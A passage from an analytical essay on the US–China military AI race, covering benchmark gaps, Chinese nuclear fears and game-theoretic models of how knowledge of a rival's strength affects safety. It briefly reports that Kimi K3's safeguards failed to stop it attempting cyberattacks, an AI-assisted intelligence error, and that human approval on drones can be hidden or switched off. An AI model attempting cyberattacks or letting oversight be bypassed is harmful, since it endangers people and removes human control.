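The two models look almost equal in mathematics because the test is too easy to separate them. CAISI combined the results with a method from school examinations that estimates the difficulty of the questions and the ability of the students together. If a model has ability θ and a task has difficulty δ, the model's chance of success is 1 / (1 + e^−(θ − δ)). CAISI then converted abilities to a scale on which each additional 200 points triples the odds of success. GPT-5.5 scored 1,260 and DeepSeek V4 scored 800, so GPT-5.5's odds of success on the same task are about 12 times DeepSeek V4's. GPT-5.5 would solve about 93 percent of the tasks that DeepSeek V4 has an even chance of solving.

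Epoch AI, which uses a different combination of benchmarks, finds that the lag has averaged seven months since 2023, ranging from four to 14. Yet Stanford University's 2026 AI Index concluded that the gap had "effectively closed". According to Business Today's *China narrows AI gap with US to near zero, Stanford report shows* (2026), the best American model was ahead by only 2.7 percent in March 2026. Both findings can be right, because a few percentage points on one test may represent many months of progress.

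The same lag in months also means a larger gap in capability when progress is faster. In *Have Chinese AI Models Caught Up to the US Frontier?*, scaling01 writes that the length of software task that models can complete doubles about every four months. At that rate, a model eight months behind can handle tasks only a quarter as long. Release dates also make the lag harder to estimate. Kimi K3 came out seven days after GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the American models it seemed to match, so anyone who took the benchmarks at face value would have put the lag at about a week.

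The estimates agree well enough to suggest that the best public American models have usually been several months ahead, but the estimates leave out nearly everything specific to war. None of the tests in the table involves recognising a camouflaged tank or flying a drone through radio jamming. Many military systems also depend on specialised models and on data that only armed forces have.

### What procurement records add

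Military purchases are the most direct evidence of what an armed force wants from AI. Reuters reviewed hundreds of Chinese research papers, patents and procurement records and found a systematic effort to use AI for military advantage (Taipei Times, 2025). One product was the Norinco P60, a vehicle powered by DeepSeek's AI that can carry out combat-support tasks on its own at 50 kilometres per hour. Communist Party officials promoted it as an early sign of how China was catching up with the United States.

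An order for such a vehicle would show that the army was interested, but not whether the vehicle works under fire or soldiers trust it. Public records probably also miss the most sensitive purchases, so an analyst could overrate a heavily advertised vehicle and know nothing about a secret cyber programme.

### What China fears about American AI

On 23 November 2026 The New York Times published a review of more than 100 recent studies by Chinese military and civilian researchers, along with interviews with experts and former US officials. Many of the studies express growing concern about American military AI. La Nouvelle Tribune's *Nucléaire : l'armée chinoise craint que l'IA des États-Unis ne détruise ses missiles* (2026) reports that some military researchers doubt China's nuclear arsenal could survive an American strike guided by AI.

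China has about 620 nuclear warheads, while the United States and Russia each have about 1,800 deployed and more in storage. To deter an attack, China needs enough missiles to survive one and strike back, and mobile missiles survive by hiding. AI might detect a launcher in large amounts of sensor data as soon as the launcher moved. Gerald Brown, a former State Department analyst, describes the Chinese fear that American forces could then strike at once in 聯合新聞網's *中國620枚核彈頭恐難保？*, a Taiwanese account of the review. Two researchers at China's Academy of Military Sciences imagine AI and other technologies cutting the time for an American nuclear decision from 15–30 minutes to 90 seconds or less. Clubic's *La dissuasion nucléaire chinoise face à l'IA américaine* says the American lead in advanced chips adds to this concern.

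The Jamestown Foundation cites a scholar at China's National Defense University who argued in 2018, before the current AI boom, that precise conventional weapons could threaten an enemy's nuclear forces. AI gives Chinese planners a new reason to worry about this threat.

La Nouvelle Tribune rightly points out that the studies contain fears and forecasts, not proof that AI can find the missiles, and that the review includes no official statement from Beijing. Military researchers may also stress a threat because they want money to counter it. There are also good technical reasons for doubt. *Може ли изкуственият интелект да промени ядреното сдържане*, a Bulgarian-language version of Winter-Levy and Lalwani's analysis for the Carnegie Endowment, argues that even advanced AI might fail to find a missile hidden under a bridge or pick out a submarine from the ocean's background noise. The attacker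 would also have to destroy hundreds of targets at once, with no room for error, and the defender would keep improving its hiding places.

*Artificial Intelligence and the Future of Strategic Stability* suggests that nuclear-armed states take more risks with AI when they doubt their ability to retaliate. If so, China could become less careful because it fears an American capability that does not exist.

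### What Americans fear about Chinese AI

American observers may overrate China. Zilan Qian, a researcher at the Centre for the Governance of AI, asked people in Washington how large a lead the United States would need before it could safely slow down, and nobody gave a clear answer. People kept describing China as catching up or about to win, even though benchmarks consistently put it months behind. Qian's *Why the US May Never Feel Comfortable Pacing* attributes this to a habit of mistaking Chinese ambitions for achievements, and resources for useful capabilities.

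In one of Qian's examples, China's lead in electricity generation is a smaller advantage in AI than it seems. China generates about twice as much electricity as the United States, but industry uses almost two-thirds of it, and advanced chips are what Chinese AI companies lack most. Observers also point to famous researchers who have moved back to China, but of 100 AI researchers of Chinese origin who worked at American institutions in 2019, 87 were still at American institutions in 2025.

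Qian's evidence concerns commercial AI and relies on the same benchmarks that leave out most of what matters in war, so it cannot show that Americans overrate China's fielded systems. Observers have also underrated Chinese AI, as the surprise over DeepSeek showed. Still, both sides infer capabilities they have not seen from resources they can see. Chinese researchers fear that American chips could make a disarming strike possible, and Americans fear that China's power stations could help it take the lead.

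### Could AI make military power easier to judge?

Some scholars expect AI to reduce this uncertainty. Rendall and colleagues are mostly pessimistic, but they acknowledge the argument that very capable AI could supply better information, help monitor arms control agreements and avoid some of the biases that lead people to misjudge a rival. Epoch AI's work on Horinger suggests how this might happen. A few analysts learned a great deal from cooling fans and parked cars, and an intelligence agency could use AI to examine every large site in a country the same way every day.

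The method works best on things that are already visible, so it would improve estimates of computing capacity and drone production much more than estimates of software quality. It could also make the nuclear problem worse, because intelligence that can count hidden missile launchers can also be used to target them.

AI can also introduce errors. Two Chinese military institutes warned in 2026 that it could amplify false information, according to Clubic. Al Bayan, summarising an analysis in The National Interest, describes an AI-assisted American intelligence report that wrongly identified a Chinese ship in the Middle East as carrying material for a nuclear weapons programme. US forces prepared to intercept the ship before senior officials discovered the mistake. Whether AI makes rivals easier to judge will depend partly on whether people check its conclusions, and they may not have time to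 do so in a crisis.

### Why safety is even harder to observe

A rival's safety effort is harder to observe than its capability. States sometimes want to show what their weapons can do, and a war eventually reveals much of the rest. Careful testing gives outsiders little to see because its main result is that accidents do not happen. A long run without known accidents could also mean that a state has been lucky or has kept its accidents secret.

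The British and American testers found that Kimi K3's safeguards failed to stop it from attempting cyberattacks. They could learn this only because they could run the model themselves, and no armed force would willingly give a rival that kind of access to its weapons. An article in War on the Rocks (2026) names states' unwillingness to disclose capabilities and the difficulty of detecting cheating as obstacles to AI arms control.

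Human control is especially easy to hide or fake. A drone that waits for a person to approve each strike can look the same in flight as one that does not, and its owner may be able to turn the approval requirement on or off in the settings. In the game with two equal states, both could stay careful only while each trusted the other to do the same. A government that can estimate a rival's computing power to within a fifth may still be unable to tell whether the rival tests its weapons properly.

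## In the simplest model of a race, does not knowing the rival's strength make states less careful?

In the game with two equal states, both knew they were level, so rivalry alone made them rush. To find out what ignorance adds, we need a model in which the states' strengths differ and we can vary what each state knows about them. *Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) sets out such a model, and much later work starts from it. The paper is about teams competing to build the first very powerful AI, but the mathematics works just as well for states.

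### The rules of the race

Each of *n* states has a capability *x*, drawn at random from between 0 and μ, with every value equally likely. The state then chooses a level of safety *s* between 0 (no precautions) and 1 (complete safety). Its score is *x* − *s*, and the state with the highest score wins and uses its system. With probability 1 − *s*, the winner's system causes a disaster that hurts everyone equally; otherwise, all goes well.

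A state values its own safe victory at 1, a disaster at 0 and a rival's safe victory at 1 − *e*, where *e* is enmity. At *e* = 0 a state does not mind who wins, and at *e* = 1 a rival's safe victory is as bad to it as a disaster. In the game with two equal states, a rival's safe victory was worth 0.2, so enmity was 0.8.

The capability range μ determines how much skill matters compared with cutting safety. A state that gives up all its safety raises its score by 1. That seldom makes up for a rival's greater skill when μ is 10, but it always does when μ is 0.1, unless the rival cuts its safety too.

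All the risk of disaster in this model comes from under-investment in safety. If every state chose complete safety, the strongest would still win and there would be no disaster. The strongest also wins in each of the equilibria below, so cutting safety adds danger without changing who wins.

### What states choose when they know nothing, something or everything

Armstrong and colleagues worked out an equilibrium for each level of knowledge, which is a set of choices where no state can gain by changing only its own choice.

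Suppose no state knows anybody's capability, not even its own. All *n* states face the same decision, so they choose the same safety *s*, and each wins with probability 1/*n*. If one state cuts its safety by a small amount ε, its chance of winning rises by ε/μ. Winning is worth *s* − (1 − *e*)*s* = *es* more than losing, so the higher chance of winning raises the state's expected payoff by *es*ε/μ. The cut also makes its system more dangerous in the cases where it would have won anyway, which lowers its expected payoff by ε/*n*. The two effects balance when *s* = μ/(*en*). If this formula gives more than 1, states choose complete safety.

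Now suppose each of two states knows its own capability but not its rival's, with *e* = 1 and μ = 2, and the rival sets its safety at half its capability. The rival's score is then also half its capability, so it is equally likely to lie anywhere between 0 and 1. A state with capability *x* and safety *s* has a score of *x* − *s*, and it wins with probability *x* − *s*. Victory is worth *s* and defeat is worth nothing, so its expected payoff is *s*(*x* − *s*), which is highest at *s* = *x*/2. The state therefore also sets its safety at half its capability, and when both states do this, neither has a reason to change. A state with a capability of 1.6 is then 80 percent safe, and one with a capability of 0.4 is 20 percent safe.

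For other values, the gain from a small cut in safety equals the loss when *es*(*n* − 1)/(1 − *s*′) = *x*, where *s*′ is how much safety rises with each unit of capability. The solution is *s* = *x*/(*en* − *e* + 1), again capped at 1.

If every state knows the others' capabilities, the leader need only worry about the state in second place, which is behind by Δ. To overtake a leader with safety *s*, the laggard has to cut its own safety to just below *s* − Δ, so victory is worth almost *s* − Δ to it. Letting the leader win is worth (1 − *e*)*s*. The laggard has no reason to overtake as long as *s* is no more than Δ/*e*, so the leader chooses a safety of Δ/*e*, up to the maximum of 1. With *e* = 1, a leader that is 0.3 ahead is 30 percent safe. Two equally strong states take no precautions.

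### Why private and public information change places

To get the overall risk, one averages over all the capabilities that the states might have. With *e* = 1, μ = 2 and private information, the stronger of two states has a capability of 4/3 on average. Its average safety is half that, or 2/3, so the risk of disaster is 33 percent. With public information, a quarter of all pairs are at least 1 apart, and their leaders are completely safe. In the other three-quarters the risk averages 56 percent, which makes 42 percent overall. The same method gives general formulas for two states:

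| What states know | Risk of disaster | If μ is small |
|---|---|---|
| Nobody's capability | 0 | 1 − μ/(2*e*), for μ below 2*e* |
| Only their own | (1 + *e*)²/(3μ²) | 1 − 2μ/(3(1 + *e*)), for μ below 1 + *e* |
| Everybody's | *e*/μ − *e*²/(3μ²) | 1 − μ/(3*e*), for μ below *e* |

These are the results for four combinations of enmity and capability range:

| Enmity *e* | Capability range μ | No information | Private information | Public information |
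|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2 | 0% | 33% | 42% |
| 0.5 | 1 | 0% | 56% | 42% |
| 0.5 | 2 | 0% | 19% | 23% |
| 1 | 1 | 50% | 67% | 67% |

States that know each other's strength are in more danger than states that know only their own when *e* = 1 and μ = 2, but in less danger when *e* = 0.5 and μ = 1. Halving both numbers leaves the risk at 42 percent when states know each other's strength, because leads become half as large but a leader also needs only half the lead to be completely safe. The risk rises when states know only their own strength, because the capability a state needs to be completely safe, 1 + *e*, falls only from 2 to 1.5 while the range of capabilities halves. Even the strongest possible state is then only 67 percent safe.

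Different states take the risks in the two cases. A state that knows only its own strength gambles if it is weak, because it will probably lose otherwise, and takes care if it is strong. A leader that also knows its rival's strength gambles if the rival is close, however strong both of them are. Three pairs of states show the difference, with *e* = 1 and μ = 2:

| Capabilities of the two states | Risk with private information | Risk with public information |
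|---|---|---|
| 1.9 and 1.8 | 5% | 90% |
| 1.2 and 0.2 | 40% | 0% |
| 0.3 and 0.2 | 85% | 90% |

The two strong states are nearly safe when neither knows the other's capability, but very likely to cause a disaster when both do. For the pair that is far apart in capability, this knowledge removes the danger completely. With these values of *e* and μ, knowing the rival's capability raises the risk of disaster whenever the laggard has more than half the leader's capability, which is true of half of all pairs.

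As skill matters more, public information becomes riskier relative to private information. A weak state can win only if its rival is also weak, and the chance that both are weak falls as 1/μ², while the chance that the two are close in skill falls only as 1/μ. With enmity *e* = 1 and μ = 10, the risk is about 1 percent with private information and 10 percent with public. Public information is never safer on average when *e* = 1, but when *e* = 0.5 it is safer if μ is below about 1.67.

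### What follows for the common argument

A government that knows its own strength in military AI but cannot judge its rival's is in the private case. In the model, not knowing the rival's strength has no fixed effect on safety. The common argument that governments would take more care if they could also see the rival's strength is true when enmity is moderate and haste counts for a lot. It is false when enmity is at its highest or skill counts for much more than haste.

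Armstrong and colleagues described the cases in which knowledge does harm as an information hazard, the term Bostrom introduced in *Information Hazards* (2011) for the risk that spreading true information causes harm. They state in their summary that danger increases the more teams know about each other's capabilities and their own, but their results do not always support this. With *e* = 0.5 and μ = 1, danger falls from 56 to 42 percent when states learn about each other. They acknowledge such cases in the body of the paper, where they suggest that teams share more when enmity and the capability range are both low, and keep their knowledge to themselves when either is high. The only advantage that holds throughout is that of the no-information case, since risk is never higher, and usually lower, when states do not know even their own strength.

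Applying this advice to the United States and China would require values for *e* and μ, which budgets and benchmarks do not provide. Whether openness makes the two countries safer also depends on the true gap between them. If American military AI is far ahead, both governments would be safer knowing it, but if the two are nearly level, knowing this could start a dangerous race.

### Enmity and the number of rivals

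Lower enmity reduces the risk at every level of knowledge, except where the risk is already zero. With μ = 2, halving enmity from 1 to 0.5 cuts the risk from 33 to 19 percent with private information and from 42 to 23 percent with public information. A state that objects less to its rival's victory has less reason to take risks to prevent it. Armstrong and colleagues therefore recommended building trust, sharing discoveries and merging projects.

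Sharing the prize has the same effect. *Safe Transformative AI via a Windfall Clause* (Bova, Müller and Harack, 2021) adds to the model a promise by companies to donate part of any enormous profits from AI. Suppose a rival's victory is normally worth nothing to a company, so that *e* = 1, and the winner promises half its profits to causes that every company values 0.6 times as much as its own profits. If the full profits are worth 1, a safe victory is then worth 0.5 + 0.3 = 0.8 to the winner and 0.3 to the loser. The loser gets 37.5 percent of what the winner gets, which is equivalent to an enmity of 0.625. A leader therefore needs a lead of 0.625, instead of 1, to be completely safe.

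Companies can divide profits more easily than states can divide a military victory. The winner must also keep its promise to share after it has won, and Bova and colleagues acknowledge that a winner might become powerful enough to obstruct the courts that should enforce the promise. Enforcing such a promise against a state that had just gained a decisive military advantage would be even harder.

More rivals usually make the race more dangerous. With *e* = 1 and μ = 2, the risk for two states is 0 percent with no information, 33 percent with private information and 42 percent with public information. A third state raises these figures to 33, 50 and 53 percent, and with five states they are 60, 67 and 67 percent. The exception is a race with private information in which skill counts for a lot. Only weak states gamble in such a race, and a weak state is less likely to win when more states compete.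 But the risk falls only slightly, from 4.7 percent with two states to 4.0 percent with five when *e* = 0.5 and μ = 4.

*The AGI Race and Existential Risk* (Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn, 2026), which uses a newer model where firms divide limited resources between speed and safety, similarly finds that splitting an industry among more firms shifts its resources towards speed. Dziuda told UChicago News (*Competition may push AI firms to favor speed over safety*) that firms may keep racing even when they expect it to leave them worse off, because a catastrophe would hurt them whether or not they took part. A state that thinks its rival is about to field a dangerous system could reason the same way.

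### How far the result depends on the assumptions

In the journal version of *Racing to the precipice*, Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman (2016) added that its lessons would be useful if the results held up in more realistic models. Several of the model's simplifications affect the comparison between knowing and not knowing who is ahead.

In the model, the highest score wins no matter how small the margin. Suppose two states know they are equal, enmity is 1, and both are 50 percent safe. Each wins half the time and expects 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.25. If one cuts its safety to 49 percent, it is sure to win and expects 0.49. The other then does better by cutting to 48 percent, and so on until hardly any safety is left. *AI development incentive gradients are not uniformly terrible*, a post on the online forum LessWrong, compares this to a cliff, because a tiny cut in safety greatly raises the chance of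 winning. When states don't know their rival's strength, no small cut is certain to put them ahead, so the chance of winning rises more gradually as they cut safety. This difference explains much of the harm that public information does in the model. Luck also makes the change more gradual, and Emery-Xu, Park and Trager (2023), in *Uncertainty, Information, and Risk in International Technology Races*, found that public information can be the safer case even at high enmity if the stronger side sometimes loses.

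In the model, only the winner's system can cause a disaster, but in a war both sides would use their systems. Emery-Xu and colleagues extended the model so that the loser's safety also matters. This raised the risk of disaster, because each state relies partly on the other's precautions and has less reason to take its own. With no information, *e* = 1 and μ = 2, their formula gives a risk of 50 percent if both systems count equally, compared with zero if only the winner's counts.

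Other kinds of contest also give reason to doubt that ignorance is generally safe. In an all-pay contest, neither side recovers its effort, whether it wins or loses, just as states do not recover what they spend on weapons. *Suppression and Empowerment in Contests* (2026) notes that in the standard two-player version, an organiser gets the most effort by disclosing nothing. If effort there corresponds to haste in an arms race, ignorance would make both sides hurry most.

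The model also fixes each state's capability from the start, so a state cannot use secrecy to build up a lead. Secrecy does more damage when rivals can add to their capability over time. *Cooperating against Catastrophe* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026) found that it is harder for two firms to both keep holding back when each can hide its latest progress, because a firm that stops holding back can get further ahead before its rival responds.

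### When some safety is free

In the model, each added unit of safety reduces performance by one unit. One commenter in *AI arms race*, a LessWrong discussion of the model, objected that developers would need to be safe in at least some respects for their systems to be effective in the real world.

Suppose a state gains no performance by cutting safety below 50 percent. With *e* = 1 and μ = 2, the risk falls from 33 to 22 percent when each state knows only its own strength, and from 42 to 11 percent when both know everything. Public information is now safer, even though enmity is at its maximum. Close rivals can no longer push each other below 50 percent, and a leader needs a lead of only 0.5 to be completely safe. A state that knows it is weak but knows nothing about its rival still cuts safety to 50 percent.

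The overlap between safety and military quality therefore reduces the danger, and it can also determine whether states are better off knowing each other's strength. If the most important precautions are ones that armed forces want anyway, the case for keeping rivals unsure of each other's strength becomes much weaker. It remains strong for precautions that only slow a force down, such as having a person approve every strike.

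### Wrong beliefs and doubts about oneself

The states in the model may lack information, but their beliefs are correct. They know the range of possible capabilities, how much danger each cut in safety adds, and how much their rival hates to lose. Real governments can be wrong about any of these, and even in this model, a leading state that underestimated its lead would cut safety needlessly.

Rivals may also disagree about how dangerous their systems are. The state that takes the danger least seriously will cut safety the most, which makes it more likely to win. This matters because the winner's level of safety determines whether there is a disaster. Rendall and colleagues warn that officials could come to tolerate a more than 10 percent risk of losing control of AI if falling behind seemed unacceptable.

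Even people who know the odds may not act on them. In *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment*, Fernández Domingos and Han (2026) had 338 people play a race in pairs, choosing repeatedly between safe and unsafe development. Unsafe choices were faster and paid more at first, but they raised the chance that a player who won or tied would suffer a setback. The maximum chance was 10, 60 or 90 percent, depending on the group. People chose the unsafe option about as often when the maximum was 90 percent as when it was 60. The opponent's choice in the previous round was a better predictor of what they did. The setback hurt only the player who had taken the risks, so the experiment does not show how people would treat a shared disaster. It does suggest that seeing a rival rush can influence people more than calculating the danger.

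The model also assumes that each side trusts the other to act rationally. A separate paper, *Racing to Ruin* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026), studies two firms that would both prefer to stop if the other did, but each suspects that the other would never stop under any circumstances. When trust is low enough, neither ever stops, and disaster is certain. Knowing the rival's strength would not help in such a race, because each side needs to know whether the rival is willing to stop.

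A state could plausibly be ignorant even of its own capability. Armstrong and colleagues pointed out that AI developers know what people and money they have but not how hard the problem is, so they cannot tell how capable they are. Emery-Xu and colleagues treat complete ignorance as an extreme, because states usually have some idea of how to build a new technology. Armed forces probably fall between complete ignorance and full knowledge, since they know what they own but cannot rehearse a war.

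In the model, this uncertainty makes states more careful, because a state that might be strong has something to lose by taking risks. With *e* = 1 and μ = 2, two states that know nothing choose complete safety. This result depends on each state thinking it is as likely to be ahead as behind, but military planners often prepare for the worst. An armed force with a capability of 1.6 that assumes it has only 0.4 will act like a weak state and be 20 percent safe, when it could have been 80 percent safe and still had a good chance of winning.

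## Does the answer change when the stronger side can still lose?

An armed force can be right about its own strength and still lose, because its new weapon fails in combat or its rival happens to find a better idea. The 2013 model excludes this possibility, since the state with the higher score always wins. Emery-Xu and colleagues added luck to the model and concluded that states are safer when they know each other's strength, unless luck plays only a small part. Their paper shows convincingly that luck usually makes states more careful, but its conclusion about knowing a rival's strength is less secure because it depends on a formula that does not fit the paper's own game.

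### How luck enters the model

As before, each of two states has a capability *x* between 0 and μ and chooses a level of safety *s*. Its performance *k* is *x* − *s*. The first state wins with probability

exp(*m*·*k*₁) / (exp(*m*·*k*₁) + exp(*m*·*k*₂)),

where exp is the exponential function and *m* is decisiveness, which determines how surely a small lead in performance brings victory. If *m* is 0, the race is a coin toss whatever the states do. As *m* grows without limit, luck disappears and the model turns into the 2013 one.

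| Decisiveness *m* | Chance that a performance lead of 0.1 wins | Safety of two states that know they are equal (*e* = 1) |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 52% | 100% |
| 4 | 60% | 50% |
| 6 | 65% | 33% |
| 10 | 73% | 20% |
| 50 | over 99% | 4% |

Emery-Xu and colleagues expect decisiveness to be low when researchers are still searching for an approach that works, and high when a new technology improves on an existing one. Nobody has measured decisiveness for military AI.

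### Why luck makes states more careful

In the 2013 model, two equal states could not both stay at 50 percent safety, because either could cut its safety by one percentage point and be certain of winning. Now suppose *m* = 4 and enmity is 1. A state that cuts its safety from 50 to 49 percent wins only 51 percent of the time. Its expected payoff is 0.51 × 0.49 = 0.2499, slightly less than the 0.25 it had before, so it has no reason to make the cut.

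The same reasoning gives a general rule for how much safety a state chooses. Suppose a state wins with probability *P* and cuts its safety *s* by a small amount ε. Its chance of winning rises by *mP*(1 − *P*)ε. With enmity at 1, victory is worth *s* and defeat is worth nothing, so the state gains *smP*(1 − *P*)ε. The cut also makes its system more dangerous when it would have won anyway, which lowers its expected payoff by *P*ε. The gain and the loss are equal when *s* = 1/(*m*(1 − *P*)), so the state chooses that level of safety, or 1 if the formula gives more than 1. Two equal states each win half the time, so their safety is 2/*m*, as in the last column of the table. At any other level of enmity *e*, it is 2/(*em*).

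*Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* (2026) applies the same idea to a simpler choice between a complete moratorium and a race at 85 percent safety. In its model, the advantage of racing against a rival that has paused equals the safety given up, 0.15, divided by the level of technological uncertainty. The advantage is 1.5 when uncertainty is 0.1 and 0.3 when uncertainty is 0.5. If this advantage works like a lead in a logistic contest between otherwise equal states, the racing state wins 82 percent of the time at the lower uncertainty and 57 percent at the higher.

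Luck can also raise the risk of disaster, because it lets less safe states win. Suppose two states know each other's strength, with *m* = 6 and *e* = 1. A leader that is 0.63 ahead in capability is 67 percent safe and wins three-quarters of the time. The laggard is 22 percent safe and wins the rest of the time, so the risk of disaster is 44 percent. Without luck, the leader would be 63 percent safe and would always win, so the risk would be 37 percent. But for two equal states, the same amount of luck cuts the risk from 100 to 67 percent.

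This explains why risk usually, but not always, rises with decisiveness. Emery-Xu and colleagues report that risk never falls as *m* rises when states know nothing or know only their own strength. When states know each other's strength, the paper shows only that risk is higher with no luck than when luck decides nearly everything. With μ = 1.44 and *e* = 0.9, the paper's equations for public information give a risk of 31 percent at *m* = 4 and about 55 percent at *m* = 20, but 49 percent with no luck.

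States that don't know any side's strength, including their own, are still the safest. At the same values, they choose complete safety until *m* reaches about 4.8, and even without luck their risk is only 20 percent.

### What the paper concludes about openness

In the paper's figure for μ = 1.44 and *e* = 0.9, private information is more dangerous than public information when *m* is below 6 and less dangerous when *m* is above 6.

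Emery-Xu and colleagues attribute the change to how strongly states respond to luck. Close rivals that know they are close have the most to gain from a small cut in safety when the race is decisive. Once luck makes that cut less valuable, they quickly become more careful. A state that does not know its rival's strength already faces an uncertain result, so Emery-Xu and colleagues expect extra luck to change its behaviour less. Weak states in particular keep taking risks because they never learn that they are too far behind to win.

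The information hazard in the figure is small, and it disappears when luck plays no part. The 2013 formulas then give a risk of 1 − 2 × 1.44/(3 × 1.9) = 49.47 percent with private information and 0.9/1.44 − 0.9²/(3 × 1.44²) = 49.48 percent with public information. An August 2023 version of the paper by Emery-Xu and colleagues labels the two cases as equal at that end of the figure. At these values, public information is more dangerous only when there is a little luck. By the published formulas, the hazard grows from zero at *m* = 6 to about six percentage points near *m* = 20, then shrinks back to zero as *m* rises further.

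The paper also gives a condition for public information to be more dangerous than private information when luck plays no part, which is that μ must exceed ((1 + *e*)³ + *e*²)/(3*e*). The cube seems to be a misprint for a square, which is what the 2013 formulas give. With *e* = 0.5, the printed condition requires μ to be above 2.4, but public information is already more dangerous at μ = 2, where the risk is 23 percent with public information and 19 percent with private.

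### A formula that does not fit the game

The paper's formula for private information has a more serious problem. When μ is so small that all states have practically the same capability, there is nothing to hide or discover, so all three levels of information must lead to the same choices. But with *m* = 4 and *e* = 1, the equations for no information and public information both give 50 percent safety, while the formula for private information gives 35 percent.

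The formula does not describe an equilibrium of the game, because states would not stay at 35 percent safety. If both did, each would win half the time and have an expected payoff of 0.173. If one state raised its safety to 50 percent, it would win only 35 percent of the time, but its expected payoff would rise to 0.176.

The formula makes states that know only their own strength look more reckless than they would be, because it adds luck to capability. In the game, luck acts on performance, which is the capability a state has left after devoting some to safety. Strong states devote more of their capability to safety, so states differ less in performance than in capability. The same amount of luck therefore matters more in the game than in the formula.

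One can instead solve the game numerically with luck added to performance. For μ = 1.44 and *e* = 0.9, this gives the approximate risks in the fourth column:

| Decisiveness *m* | No information | Private information, published formula | Private information, solved directly | Public information |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 0% | 36% | 24% | 31% |
| 7 | 7% | 45% | 38% | 47% |
| No luck | 20% | 49% | 49% | 49% |

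At *m* = 4, public information is five points safer than private under the published formula but seven points more dangerous under the direct solution. The direct solution also removes the change of order at *m* = 6, so that private information is safer at both levels of luck.

Luck also weakens the case for openness when enmity is moderate. With *e* = 0.5, μ = 1 and no luck, the risk is 56 percent when states know only their own strength and 42 percent when they also know their rival's. Raising luck to *m* = 10 lowers both risks to roughly 35 percent, a much larger drop for states that know only their own strength.

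These results cover only a few combinations of values, and others could turn out differently. Still, they remove the main reason to think that luck makes openness safer between bitter rivals. The paper's finding that private information is always at least as dangerous as no information still holds at the values in the table, although its general proof relies on the faulty formula.

Emery-Xu, Park and Trager warn in their online summary, *Information in risky technology races*, against trusting any single model too much, including their own. In support of their model, they observe that leading AI laboratories regularly publish what their systems can do and still invest heavily in safety, although the 2013 model predicts that close rivals who know they are close will abandon safety. This fits the idea that luck makes racing less attractive, but laboratories also have customers and reputations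 to protect. Their behaviour also gives little evidence of whether they would be more or less careful if they kept their abilities secret.

### Doubt about the rival and doubt about victory

In these models, states are usually more careful when they are unsure that a lead will bring victory, because they could give up safety and still lose. Uncertainty about a rival's strength can make them less careful when enmity is moderate, but more careful when it is higher.

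Certainty about what wins wars could be dangerous. If every government learned from a war that a small advantage in autonomous drones was decisive, *m* would rise, and two equal rivals would have more reason to cut safety even though neither had learned anything new about the other.

States act on how decisive they believe the race is, and they may be wrong. The US defence secretary's statement that "speed wins" in military AI implies that *m* is high. Emery-Xu and colleagues warn that exaggerated claims of rapid, certain progress can raise the risk by influencing these beliefs. They also suggest that a state that doubts the race is decisive might still cut safety because it thinks its rival believes it is.

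The effect of decisiveness depends on enmity, which in this model also reflects how much is at stake. Emery-Xu and colleagues point out that even bitter rivals have little reason to neglect safety for a new fighter jet or tank, because coming second does them only a little more harm than coming first. For equal states, the model gives a safety level of 2/(*em*), where *e* is enmity and *m* is decisiveness. If rivals are improving a drone they understand well (*m* = 20) but the winner gains little (*e* = 0.1), both choose complete safety. If they are developing a poorly understood weapon that might decide a war (*m* = 4, *e* = 1), both choose only 50 percent. A poorly understood technology can therefore be more dangerous to race for, even though luck plays a larger part in who wins, because more depends on winning.

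### When the loser's carelessness counts too

In a war, the loser's system can cause a disaster too, so Emery-Xu and colleagues also solve the model with a weight of γ on the winner's safety and 1 − γ on the loser's. At γ = 1 only the winner's safety matters, and at γ = 0.5 both sides' safety matters equally.

The effect is large. If states know nothing about anybody's strength, their safety is the old level (before the cap at 1) times γ + (1 − γ)(1 − *e*). With *e* = 0.9 and equal weights, this factor is 0.55. At μ = 1.44 and *m* = 5, it raises the risk from about 1 percent to 46 percent. When luck plays no part, it raises the risk from 20 to 56 percent.

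States take less care because each bears the full burden of its own precautions, while part of the benefit goes to its rival if the rival loses. Pollution works in a similar way. Emery-Xu and colleagues note that countries have cut sulphur emissions far more than nitrogen oxides since 1985, and that a country keeps much more of the benefit from cutting sulphur.

The loser is usually the weaker state, which tends to take more risks, and its carelessness now adds to the danger. If enmity is below its maximum, some weak states respond by taking more care, because they still gain something from a rival's safe victory and can now make that victory safer. Moderately strong states may then become the most dangerous. In the paper's simulations, overall risk still rises at every level of information as the loser's safety matters more.

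The online summary suggests that governments worried about losers' systems should therefore focus more on the most capable states, for example by sharing safety knowledge with the leader. That would help if the leader lacked the knowledge, but it would help less if the leader already knew how to make its systems safe and did not want to slow down to do it.

### Moves, beliefs and the price of safety

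Each state in the model chooses its level of safety once. A real government can change its testing rules every year and may respond to what its rival does, so knowing the rival's actions can matter as well as knowing its strength.

*Racing to Ruin*, by Fudenberg and Koh, models two firms that watch each other and can stop developing a dangerous technology at any time, so it can show effects of the speed of news that a one-move model cannot. If each firm sees immediately when the other stops, both stop by a certain level of danger, because each knows its rival will follow. If the news arrives too slowly, racing forever can become an equilibrium, since a firm that stops may wait a long time for its rival to do the same. But when firms trust each other only moderately, somewhat faster news can lead each to wait for the other to stop first, and only much faster news restores an early end to the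 race.

The states in Emery-Xu and colleagues' model also share the same correct beliefs about μ, *m* and *e*, and they mind a disaster equally. When the paper relaxes the last assumption, a state that minds a disaster less takes less care, which makes its rival less careful too. The researchers expect autocracies to be less careful because democracies tend to do more to avoid casualties in war, though behavior in war is indirect evidence of how either would treat an AI accident. If they are right, a democracy would be less safe against an autocracy than against another democracy, even if it knew equally well how strong each rival was.

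In the model, safety only slows a state down, and each unit of safety reduces performance by the same amount. The researchers called this restrictive in the August 2023 version of their paper. They cited other work in which states choose more safety when the first precautions reduce performance a little and the last ones reduce it a lot. This seems closer to military practice, where a basic test that reveals a fatal fault may cause little delay and help the weapon work.

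The same version points to another doubt, about whether safety work achieves anything. The states in the model know exactly how much each precaution reduces the danger, but armed forces do not, because a test may miss the faults that matter in war. The researchers expect a state that dislikes risk to spend less on safety when it is unsure of the results, which would make the race more dangerous. Such a state could reasonably put its money into a faster weapon if it trusted its estimates of speed more than its estimates of safety.

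### Experiments on hidden and visible strength

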